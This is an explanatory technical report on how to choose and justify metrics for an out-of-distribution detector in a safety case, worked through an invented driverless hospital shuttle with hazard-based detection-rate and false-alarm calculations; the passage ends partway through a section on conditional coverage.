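# Choosing metrics to show that an out-of-distribution detector is adequate for a safety-critical task

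## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what a safety case asks of it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is software that monitors a machine-learning model's inputs and raises an alarm when one looks unlike the model's training data. Engineers add one because neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence, so the answer alone does not show that something has gone wrong. Researchers study these detectors for cars, drones, aircraft and surgical robots, where an error can injure someone before anyone has time to notice it. A detector that works well enough for sorting photographs may be useless on a vehicle, where the alarm must come early enough for the vehicle to respond.

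### One image on its way through the shuttle

The running example is an invented driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a fixed loop on a hospital campus, in daylight, at no more than 20 km/h, with no attendant on board. It does not run in snow or thick fog. A forward camera delivers ten images a second. A neural network, called the monitored model, draws a box around every pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and fixed obstacle in the image, and the shuttle brakes for whatever is in its path. A real shuttle would probably have other sensors too, but this one has only the camera so that the detector's contribution is easy to see.

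Suppose a worker crosses the road carrying a large sheet of mirror glass. The camera records a reflection of the road and sky where his body should be, and the model draws no box. The detector computes an unfamiliarity score from the same image, say 0.91, and compares it with a threshold of 0.80 that the engineers fixed before the shuttle entered service. The score is above the threshold, so the alarm goes off and triggers the fallback (the system's response to an alarm), which here is a controlled stop.

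The shuttle needs just under 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h when braking at 2 metres per second squared. Processing the image and applying the brakes takes half a second, which adds nearly 3 metres. An alarm therefore prevents the collision if the glass is 15 metres ahead, but not if it is 6 metres ahead. The engineers could lower the threshold to get more and earlier alarms, but the shuttle would then also stop unnecessarily more often.

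Detectors compute their scores in several ways, which Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The method that needs the least computation treats low confidence in the model's own output as a sign of trouble. Other detectors measure how far the model's internal features, the numbers that its hidden layers compute from an image, lie from those of the training images. Others leave the monitored model alone and use a separate model of the inputs. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns to compress and restore the training images, and an image that it restores badly is probably of an unfamiliar kind. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting experimental results across the field and drew no conclusion about which approach works best.

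A separate model of the inputs can be very simple. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a detector for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image. The detector rejects a new image when any of these properties has an extreme value that rarely occurred in training.

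The fallback deserves as much attention as the score. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of monitoring cover the alarm but include little about what should follow it. Common choices are handing control to a person, which is dangerous when the reaction must be fast, and emergency braking, which is dangerous on a motorway. A controlled stop suits a slow shuttle on a campus road better than either, though it could endanger a cyclist riding close behind.

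### Three boundaries that people confuse

An input can lie "outside" in three different senses, and an argument that mixes them will count the wrong things.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for. The term comes from automotive safety, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adopted it for machine-learning components, giving environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions as examples. For the shuttle, the ODD is the campus loop in daylight, at up to 20 km/h, without snow or thick fog. Because these limits are written down, simple rules can check many of them using a clock, a satellite position and a weather sensor.

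An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those drawn from the training distribution, the statistical source of the training data. This definition doesn't set a sharp boundary. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a standard set of small photographs, brightened in steps. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the images already look different but the model still classifies about four out of five correctly, and the definition doesn't settle whether they count as OOD.

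The model scope is the set of inputs on which the monitored model is correct. Guérin and colleagues write it as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. The scope belongs to one particular model: after retraining it will probably be different, even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. For a model that draws boxes, someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues required the overlap between the drawn box and the true box to reach 0.7 of the area that the two cover together, where most applications settle for 0.5, and they counted a whole image as wrong if it contained one missing or one spurious box. A laxer rule would have given the same network a larger scope.

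The table places six images from the shuttle's camera against these boundaries.

| What the camera sees | Inside the ODD? | Inside the training distribution? | Inside the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on a marked crossing, overcast afternoon; the model finds her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult in a grey coat against a grey wall, a common sight in the training images; the model misses him | Yes | Yes | No |
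| Cargo bicycle of a build absent from the training images; the model still marks a cyclist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worker behind a sheet of mirror glass; the model draws no box | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian under a street lamp at night, in a scene like those from the developers' evening drives; the model finds her | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian on a snow-covered road; the model misses him | No | No | No |

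The examples of the man in the grey coat and the cargo bicycle show that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are different tasks. In practice, data gathered for training sometimes includes images from outside the ODD, like the night image, although a careful developer would collect data to match the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway images against the range of aircraft positions and attitudes in their ODD, only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside it. They removed the rest before training.

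Published studies define "OOD" and "out of model scope" in different ways. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use "OOD" both for inputs outside the ODD and for inputs inside it that the model has not learned. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, while a rare European sign with few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may still fail on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives "out of model scope" a second meaning, applying it to inputs for which the network's internal representation lacks the features that its predictions rely on. This definition does not include whether the prediction is correct. Anyone who uses a published figure in a safety argument should check which definition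 it is based on.

### Changed appearance and new content

Low sun, a dirty lens or a loose camera mount causes covariate shift, in which the shuttle's images look different but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. Semantic shift introduces new content, mainly classes absent from the training data, such as a horse on the campus road. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, so one image can show both, such as an image of a horse against low sun.

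Usage of "semantic shift" also varies. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and use "semantic shift" only for familiar classes with unusual attributes or in unusual positions, such as an overturned truck. From here on, this report uses the wider, more common sense, which includes new classes.

Most research on OOD detection aims to detect new classes. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) say this is because developers usually expect a model to cope with changed appearance, but no model can correctly label a class missing from its list of labels. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where rejecting anything that deviates from the training data may be reasonable. The shuttle's engineers must consider both kinds of shift, since sun glare can hide a pedestrian as thoroughly as mirror glass can.

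A detector's success at detecting one kind is weak evidence that it will detect the other. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors designed to find new content relied heavily on changed appearance. They did well when the new content also looked very different, and much worse when the test included familiar classes with an altered look. Such a detector might stop the shuttle for every pedestrian in low sun and fail to flag a strange object in perfect light.

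### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

For each case, the model's output is either safe to use or dangerously wrong, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to help counts as no alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output dangerously wrong | Caught error (true positive): the shuttle stops in time | Missed error (false negative): the shuttle drives on towards the obstacle |
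| Model's output safe to use | False alarm (false positive): the shuttle stops for nothing | Correct silence (true negative): the shuttle drives on |

The upper row matters most in must-catch scenarios, which are unfamiliar situations where the monitored model could make an error that causes harm in the task. The detection rate is the share of dangerous model errors in those scenarios for which the alarm comes in time to act. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate comes from the lower row and measures how often, per input or per hour, the alarm sounds when the output was safe to use.

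Suppose a test set has 1,000 images from must-catch scenarios, and the model is dangerously wrong on 50 of them. The detector raises a timely alarm on 45 of those 50 and a false alarm on 19 of the 950 images with safe outputs. The detection rate is 45/50, or 90%, the miss rate is 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 19/950, or 2% per image. At ten images a second, the camera delivers 36,000 images an hour, so the same false-alarm rate in ordinary driving would mean about 720 false alarms an hour. Even if they came in unbroken runs of 20 images, the shuttle would make 36 needless stops an hour.

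Images are often the wrong unit for the upper row too. An episode is one continuous encounter with a scenario, so a worker who stays in view for four seconds produces one episode but 40 images. One alarm early in the episode is enough for the shuttle, while 20 alarms in the last two seconds may come too late to help. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says whether it counts images or episodes.

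Two further terms describe the consequences of these outcomes. Residual hazard is the harm or dangerous error that remains with the detector in place. Availability cost is the useful service lost because the detector rejects outputs that were safe to use. Dario and colleagues measure both as shares of all images, so the shuttle's five missed errors would give a residual hazard of 0.5% and its 19 false alarms an availability cost of 1.9%. The same five images give a miss rate of 10%, so quoting the 0.5% without its denominator makes the detector look twenty times better.

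The words "positive" and "negative" cause more confusion than any of these. In the table an alarm is the positive outcome, as it is for Ferreira and colleagues and in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive when describing how anomaly detectors are scored, as does *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), so a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the detector let through. The meaning of a popular benchmark figure, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, therefore depends on the convention. Suppose a study reports 10%. If alarms are positive, the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, misses 5%, and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones. If normal inputs are positive, it accepts 95% of the familiar inputs and misses 10% of the unfamiliar ones, which is twice the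 miss rate. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another and switch conventions without saying so. From here on, "positive" always means an alarm.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues describe it as the most widely used way of deciding whether a system is safe enough. Someone with the authority must approve the safety case before the system enters service, and the operator must keep the case up to date afterwards.

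In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts a property of the system or one of its parts. Evidence is factual material such as a test report. An argument is the set of reasons why the evidence justifies the claim. A top claim like "the shuttle is acceptably safe" is too vague for any test report to support or refute, so whoever writes the case breaks it down into claims narrow enough to test directly against evidence. Each step in this breakdown needs its own justification, because the narrower claims can all be true without establishing the broader one.

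One of these narrower claims is about the detector. "The detector is robust" would be no improvement on the top claim. Hodge and colleagues want requirements for OOD detection that developers can measure, such as a stated false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate. Such a requirement is testable, but the safety case still needs a reason to think those particular rates would protect anyone. For the shuttle, the case must support the claim that, on the campus loop and within the stated ODD, the detector keeps harm from unfamiliar scenarios below a stated limit.

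The detector caught 45 of the 50 errors, which is evidence only that it did well on those images. To support the broader claim, the shuttle's engineers have to show that the images represent the unfamiliar scenes the shuttle will meet, that 50 errors are enough to estimate the detection rate, and that the harm stays below the limit when the detector misses one error in ten.

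## Deciding which unfamiliar scenarios the detector must catch

A detection rate depends on which cases the evaluator includes in the denominator. Some published evaluations count every input from outside the training distribution. Others count every input that the monitored model gets wrong, and a few count only the errors that can hurt someone. The same alarms can therefore give an excellent detection rate by one count and a poor one by another.

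Suppose the shuttle's engineers run 1,000 episodes on a test track and sort them afterwards.

| Kind of episode | Number | Episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene, model correct | 820 | 8 |
| Familiar scene, model wrong | 30 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar scene, model correct | 100 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar scene, model wrong, nobody in danger | 30 | 27 |
| Unfamiliar scene, model dangerously wrong | 20 | 18, of which 8 came in time to stop |

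The detector raised an alarm in 135 of the 150 unfamiliar episodes (90%) and in 48 of the 80 episodes where the model was wrong (60%). Of the 20 dangerous errors in unfamiliar scenes, it caught 8 in time (40%).

The false-alarm rate also depends on what the detector must catch. It is 1.3% (11 of the 850 episodes with familiar scenes) if the target is unfamiliar scenes, and 10.7% (98 of the 920 episodes without a model error) if the target is model errors. The second rate is higher because it counts the 90 alarms in unfamiliar scenes that the model handled correctly as false alarms.

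### Unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for errors

Labelling inputs as familiar or unfamiliar is convenient because a researcher can do it without running the monitored model and can reuse the labels for any model trained on the same data. In the usual benchmark, the test images that come with the training set count as familiar and images from another collection count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues point out that only the training images are indisputably familiar, so whoever builds the benchmark has to judge which other images are familiar.

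They then measured how well this target stands in for model errors. They took three sets of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with images they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes that make a network fail. The resulting 27 OOD datasets and two network architectures gave 54 test scenarios.

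The researchers knew which images were OOD, so in the first experiment they could simulate a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every familiar one. They then measured its recall, the fraction of the network's errors it would stop. Median recall was below 0.93 over the 18 scenarios with new classes, which should have been easy because the network can't be right on any OOD image. The detector missed errors because the network also got some familiar images wrong, and the detector accepted all of those. Recall was even lower for altered and attacked images, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

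How many errors a perfect OOD detector stops depends heavily on the mix of inputs. If a share u of all inputs belongs to new classes, and the network errs on a share e of the familiar ones, the recall of a perfect OOD detector is

R = u / (u + (1 − u)e).

When half the inputs are new (u = 0.5) and e = 0.08, R is about 93%. On a road where one input in a hundred is new, R is 11% for the same network and the same perfect detector. A benchmark in which half the images are new therefore can't show that the detector will catch most of the network's errors in service.

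In a second experiment, Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once with OOD images as the target and once with model errors, and the rankings differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of the network's internal features on the training data and rejects inputs whose features fall outside it. It clearly had the highest recall for model errors, but not for OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor from the OOD results could have passed over the one that caught the most errors.

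The target also affects how to build a monitor. When the researchers fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to training images that the network had classified correctly, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with little change in precision. The gain is small, but this change to the fitting has almost no downside.

These benchmarks are old and use small images, and the networks only had to choose one label per image. The 0.93 and the ranking are therefore weak evidence about a current network that draws boxes around objects in road scenes. The reasoning behind them still applies, because any model makes some errors on familiar inputs and an OOD detector isn't designed to find them.

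Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by their ability to catch model errors. With labelled data, finding those errors only requires running the model and comparing its answers with the true ones. They also want the tests to include OOD images, which earlier studies of error detection had rarely used.

### Objections to counting only errors

An error count needs a right answer to compare with, and unfamiliar content may not have one. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, gives the example of showing a picture of a cat to a network that estimates an aircraft's angle of approach to a runway, where no angle is correct. The shuttle has a milder version of this problem because its model has no class for animals. If it marks a horse as a cyclist, people labelling the data will disagree about whether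 that is an error, although the shuttle brakes either way. In service, no true answers are available, which is why Dario and colleagues call the model scope "purely theoretical".

A model can also be right by luck. Suppose the shuttle's model finds a patient on an unusual trolley only because the blanket resembles a coat in the training images. With a different blanket, it would miss the patient. If the detector is meant to catch model errors, an alarm in this case counts as false, yet most engineers would welcome it. Under the feature-based definition in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the system would discard a prediction made without the relevant features, even if the image lay well inside the ODD and several networks agreed. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) suggests a simpler check for luck,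 which is to run the network on many slightly altered copies of an input and see whether its answer holds.

Some engineers want an alarm for anything abnormal, as a precaution. Cheng and colleagues let a detector accept an input only if it lies inside the specified operating domain and the network is certain about it, so anything outside the domain should raise an alarm, even if the network would have handled it correctly. Dario and colleagues, whose error-based monitor did poorly on corrupted images, accept a high rejection rate for such images because they are rare in practice. That argument doesn't hold where such images are common. On a campus with light mist most autumn mornings, for example, the same policy could keep the shuttle parked for weeks.

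These objections show that one correct output is weak evidence that an alarm was unnecessary, but they don't make unfamiliarity a good measure of danger.

### Defining "out of distribution" by performance

Valentin redefines "out of distribution". He starts with a runway image that has an eagle in one corner. If no training image contained an eagle, this one can't have come from the training distribution, yet a good runway model should handle it without trouble.

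His definition uses a family of models, which developers can obtain by retraining with different random seeds, architectures or samples of the training data. An input is in-distribution if it meets all of these conditions:

- A true answer exists.
- The models' uncertainty estimates are very likely to be reliable for it, so that, for example, ranges stated with 90% confidence contain the true value about 90% of the time.
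- All the models give nearly the same prediction.

Every other input is out of distribution. The eagle image would probably meet the conditions, but the cat picture fails the first. Using a family of models also reduces the role of luck, because an input that only one trained network gets right does not qualify.

The definition has two weaknesses as a rule for labelling test data. First, models with a similar structure can agree and all be wrong, as Valentin acknowledges. If the engineers retrained the shuttle's network five times and tested each version on the worker behind the mirror glass, all five might draw no box, just as they would for an empty road. Second, the condition on uncertainty is hard to check, because reliability in this sense is a property of many predictions together. Valentin estimates that a test with a 10% error margin needs about 10,000 samples to keep the chance of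 failing a sound model below 1%, and the engineers will not have that many images of people carrying mirrors. The definition is more useful for describing the inputs on which a model can be trusted than for sorting rare scenes one by one.

### A paper that wants the opposite remedy

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also find a mismatch between what detectors measure and what people want from them. They object that popular detectors, which score feature distance or the network's confidence, don't establish whether an input comes from a different distribution. They still want detectors to establish this, whereas Guérin and colleagues would give up that target.

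They tested the first kind by training a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showing it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two were almost the same. A detector based on feature distance scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

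Detectors based on the network's confidence failed differently. Photographs of several objects are common in a standard training set, but the network often assigns no label to them with high confidence. When Li and colleagues tested how well these detectors separated such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Larger networks helped, but slowly. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network, its AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, but the experiment doesn't show that, because a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images.

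A separate model of the inputs, fitted to familiar images, estimates only how probable an input x is under the training distribution. Deciding whether x is OOD requires comparing that with p(x|OOD), how probable x is under the unfamiliar source. Nobody can write down p(x|OOD) for everything that might appear on a campus road.

If a detector flags a familiar but crowded photograph that the network labels wrongly, Li and colleagues count a false alarm, while Guérin and colleagues count a success. If the network calls a dog a cat and the detector raises no alarm, both groups count a failure, even though the mistake makes no difference to a shuttle that brakes for either animal. The results of Li and colleagues are therefore good evidence against a claim that a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs, but they are much less informative about whether it catches dangerous errors, which is what the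 shuttle's safety case has to show.

### Errors that can cause harm

An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how much changes when the detector's target is harm. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a network to pick up a box and move it to a goal. It succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes under training conditions. They then ran 100 episodes in each of five changed settings, such as a box twenty times heavier or a sphere in place of the box. They counted a drop as a critical event if the object fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 cm onto the table. Some of the changes did little damage. For example, when the box started near the edge of the table, the arm still succeeded in 89 episodes, and only 12 had a critical event.

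The researchers first labelled every moment in a changed setting as OOD. By that measure, the three detectors did well, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers then tested whether alarms came early enough to prevent harm. They replayed each episode that had a critical event, switching to the fallback (stopping the arm) one step earlier each time until it prevented the event. An alarm counted as a success only if it came before the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the event. On average, the detectors caught 52% to 65% of critical events, with false-positive rates of 81% to 85%.

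Some of the contrast arises because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, while the second evaluation used one threshold that accepted 99% of the familiar data. The percentages also come from one simulated arm. Even so, the high AUROC did not show that the detectors would miss at least a third of the critical events.

Haider and colleagues also found that when the box was moving, the fallback could have prevented only 27 of 68 critical events, no matter how early the alarm came. A task-based target reveals such limits before anyone credits the detector with protection it can't give.

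For the shuttle's safety case, harm is the right basis for the detection rate, because the top claim is about injuries. The other two labels are still worth recording for every test episode. They help engineers see whether the detector classified a missed error as familiar, or whether a false alarm came from a strange scene that the model handled well.

The must-catch list covers only unfamiliar scenes, so it leaves out the man in the grey coat, although he is in as much danger as the worker behind the mirror. The safety case needs other evidence for errors in familiar scenes, such as tests of the model itself or a second sensor. Without it, the detector's good results may hide the fact that nobody has counted these errors.

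### From hazard analysis to the list

The following procedure combines the steps Haider and colleagues propose with Hodge and colleagues' method of deriving a component's requirements from the hazards of the whole system.

1. List the ways in which the task can injure someone, including through the fallback. The shuttle can hit a person, hit an object hard enough to throw passengers from their seats, or stop so suddenly that a cyclist runs into the back of it.
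2. Trace each injury to the model outputs that could cause it. A missing box can lead to either kind of collision, and a box around nothing can lead to the sudden stop. A wrong class matters only if the shuttle would behave differently because of it.
3. Look for unfamiliar conditions that could produce those outputs. Start inside the ODD with rare objects, new objects and changes in appearance, then add conditions outside the ODD that the shuttle's clock, satellite position and weather sensor can't recognise. Describe each condition by what the camera can see. Cheng and colleagues note that a detector is unlikely to tell from an image whether a street is in Munich or in another German city, so "an unfamiliar part of town" would be a useless entry.
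4. Run the model on a few examples of each condition and record how it errs. Where there are no examples, assume that it will err.
5. Calculate the last moment at which an alarm still helps. If a scenario leaves no time, assign it to another safeguard, such as a lower speed limit, and claim no credit for the detector.
6. Write a labelling rule that says what counts as a dangerous error and what counts as a timely alarm. Do this before testing the detector, so that nobody can adjust the rule to suit the results.
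7. Review the list whenever the developers retrain the model or the route changes.

The list is meant for testing. Developers who also train the detector on it may end up with one that catches little beyond the listed scenarios. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice. The list also cannot include scenarios that nobody has thought of, and finding those takes separate work.

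### Three rows for the shuttle

At 20 km/h the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres a second and needs about 10.5 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. The time available for an alarm is therefore the distance at which the object comes into view minus 10.5 metres, all divided by 5.6 metres a second. The frequencies and distances below are invented, and a real operator would have to get them from campus records and site surveys.

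| | Fallen load | Unusual mobility aid | Harmless new advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A roll of grey carpet lies across the lane after falling from a van | A patient lying face down on a self-propelled trolley comes out from behind a parked van | A large new poster hangs on the wall of a bus shelter |
| Hazard | The impact throws passengers from their seats | The shuttle hits the patient | None from the poster; a needless stop could endanger a cyclist behind |
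| Frequency | Once in 2,000 operating hours | Once in 200 operating hours | Four times an hour, once on every lap |
| Expected model error | No box, because the carpet looks like road surface | No box, or a box marked "fixed obstacle" while the trolley is moving | Usually none |
| Time available | In view at 35 m: 4.4 seconds | In view at 16 m: 1.0 second | Not applicable |
| Labelling rule | Dangerous if no box covers the part of the load in the shuttle's path at 10.5 m; the alarm must come by then | Dangerous if at 10.5 m there is no box, or the box is marked "fixed obstacle" while the trolley is moving towards the path; the alarm must come by then | Any alarm is false if the model's output for the real road users in view is safe to use |
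| On the must-catch list? | Yes | Yes | No |

The class of the box matters in the trolley row but not in the carpet row. If the model marks the carpet as a vehicle, the shuttle stops for it anyway, so the rule doesn't count the mistake. If the model marks the trolley as a fixed obstacle at the roadside, the shuttle would plan its path as if the trolley will stay where it is.

The detector also has less time to catch the trolley than the carpet. The camera takes ten images per second, so a detector that waited for fifteen high scores in a row, to avoid false alarms, would need about 1.5 seconds. It would have ample time for the carpet but would always be too late for the trolley.

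The poster is as unfamiliar as the carpet, so a test that targeted unfamiliar inputs would count an alarm for the poster as a success. If the detector raised that alarm on every lap, the shuttle would make 8,000 needless stops in the 2,000 hours between fallen loads. The poster's row does not cover a real pedestrian who stands in front of the poster and blends into the picture. That pedestrian can be in danger, so the scene needs its own row on the must-catch list.

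The labelling rule for the trolley also has to account for outputs that are correct by luck. The engineers can stage the scene with different blankets, postures and trolleys. If the model finds the patient in only some of these variations, they should record its correct outputs as unstable. They then count alarms on those outputs separately, so that these alarms neither raise the detection rate nor add to the false alarms.

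## Deriving the required detection rate from the hazard limit

The must-catch list determines which errors count toward the detection rate, but not how high the rate has to be. The required rate has to be derived from the safety objectives. Ferreira and colleagues say that how to derive monitor requirements from safety objectives is one of the questions a monitor's designer has to answer. For the shuttle, the objective is a limit on harm per operating hour.

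Someone with authority over the whole system sets that limit by deciding how much harm to tolerate and dividing it among the hazards. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how aviation can arrive at its figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If ten systems each have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of the hundred should occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can be allowed to occur about once in a billion hours. Suppose a similar division limits the shuttle's unfamiliar scenarios to 5 harms in 10 million operating hours.

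### Harm per hour with the detector in place

The expected harm per hour is

H = λ · p · e · [1 − d(1 − q)] + F · s.

| Symbol | Meaning | Shuttle's value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Must-catch scenarios per operating hour | 0.001 |
| p | Chance that the model makes a dangerous error in such a scenario | 0.1 |
| e | Chance that a dangerous error causes harm if nothing corrects it | 0.1 |
| d | Detection rate | To be found |
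| q | Share of those harms that the fallback fails to prevent after a timely alarm | 0.01 |
| F | False alarms per operating hour | 0.01 |
| s | Chance that a false alarm causes harm | 0.00001 |

All the values are invented. The fallen load, which occurs once in 2,000 hours, accounts for half of λ. The patient on the self-propelled trolley would add 0.005 to λ if he appeared once in 200 hours, so we assume that the hospital has since built a separate path and a trolley strays onto the road only once in 4,000 hours, which adds 0.00025. The rest of the must-catch list makes up the remaining 0.00025.

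Without a detector, the harm is λ · p · e, which here is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 per hour. This is twenty times the limit. The square bracket is the fraction of this harm that remains once the detector is running. The detector raises a timely alarm for a fraction d of the errors, and the fallback then prevents a fraction 1 − q of the harm from those errors, so together they remove a fraction d(1 − q) of the total. Late alarms already lower d, so q should count only the cases where the fallback fails after a timely alarm, for example because of weak brakes or wet leaves.

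The last term, F · s, is the harm that false alarms cause. For the shuttle it is 0.01 × 0.00001, or 1 in 10 million per hour. That leaves 4 in 10 million for missed errors and failed stops, which is 4% of the harm without a detector. The requirement is therefore

1 − 0.99d ≤ 0.04, so d ≥ 0.96/0.99 ≈ 0.97.

For any limit L, the same steps give

d ≥ [1 − (L − F · s)/(λ · p · e)] / (1 − q).

The detector caught 45 of 50 dangerous errors, an observed detection rate of 90%. With these values, a true rate of 90% would allow about 12 harms in 10 million hours, more than twice the limit. Showing that a detector's true rate reaches 97% requires testing it on far more than 50 dangerous errors.

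### When no detector could meet the limit

The required rate rises quickly with the number of must-catch scenarios. In this table, only λ changes.

| Must-catch scenarios per hour | Harm per hour without a detector | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 in 100,000 | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.97 |
| 0.002 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.004 | 4 in 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10 in 100,000 | 1.006 (impossible) |

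When λ is ten times larger than first assumed, even a perfect detector leaves 11 harms in 10 million hours. Ten come from stops that fail after a timely alarm, and one comes from false alarms. Money spent on a better detector would therefore be wasted, but if the engineers improved the fallback until it failed only once in 1,000 times, the required detection rate would drop to 0.997, which is possible in principle but very demanding. Retraining the model on the listed scenarios might reduce p, and changing the route might reduce λ. Without the separate path for trolleys, λ would be nearly 0.006, so on these figures the path prevents harms that no detector could prevent.

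It is worth doing this check before anyone compares detectors. No detector can meet the limit if

λ · p · e · q + F · s > L.

### False alarms as a source of harm

A missed error can cause harm only during a rare scenario, whereas a false alarm can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby similarly point out that rare demands on a protection system reduce the risk from missed failures but not from needless activations. At ten images a second, F = 0.01 allows one false alarm in 3.6 million images. A detector that caused 36 needless stops an hour, as in the first example, would reach 720 times the whole harm limit through false alarms alone. One that stopped for the new poster on every lap would reach 80 times the limit.

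A threshold that misses fewer errors also raises more false alarms, so an intermediate threshold may cause the least total harm. The table shows the harms per 10 million hours at four invented settings for one detector.

| Detection rate | False alarms per hour | Harm from missed errors and failed stops | Harm from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.002 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
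| 0.98 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |

The setting with the highest detection rate is the most dangerous of the four, so a requirement that specifies only d would be incomplete. The shuttle's engineers should require both a detection rate of at least 0.97 and at most one false alarm in 100 hours.

False alarms belong in the safety calculation when the fallback takes away something people need at that moment. Some safety engineers leave them out. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), for example, argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that if a conventional safety function protects the system, an AI component that triggers it unexpectedly creates a reliability problem, which is easier to manage than a safety problem. That is reasonable for a railway signal that switches to "stop", but wrong for a case like American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft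 treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was in a series of stalls and was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor had worked as specified, so better software testing would not have helped.

Littlewood and Rushby also weight missed failures and false alarms by how severe their worst consequences are. The shuttle's equation weights every harm equally, so a passenger bruised in a needless stop counts as much as a patient run over. If the injuries differ that much, it is better to set a separate limit for each severity and repeat the calculation.

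### Why the detection rate must be conditional on model errors

Suppose the detector misses 5% of unfamiliar inputs and the model gets 10% of unfamiliar inputs wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives an undetected error rate of 0.5%, but this is correct only if the misses and the errors are independent. If the same weakness causes both failures, the model could be wrong on every input the detector misses, and the undetected error rate would be 5%.

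The detector misses 5% of unfamiliar inputs in both cases, but the detection rate d counts only model errors, so it is 95% in the independent case and 50% in the worst case. With d at 50%, the shuttle would cause about ten times the permitted harm.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse this problem for any "primary" component with a checker. They call the conditional rate coverage, meaning the probability that the checker flags a failure given that the primary has failed. In the shuttle's terms, let p(x) be the chance that the model errs in scenario x, and m(x) the chance that the detector misses an error there. The probability of an undetected error in a randomly chosen scenario is then

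P(undetected error) = mean of p(x) × mean of m(x) + Cov(p(x), m(x)).

The covariance is positive when the detector tends to miss errors in the scenarios where the model errs most often. An invented set of 10,000 must-catch scenarios shows how large the covariance's effect can be.

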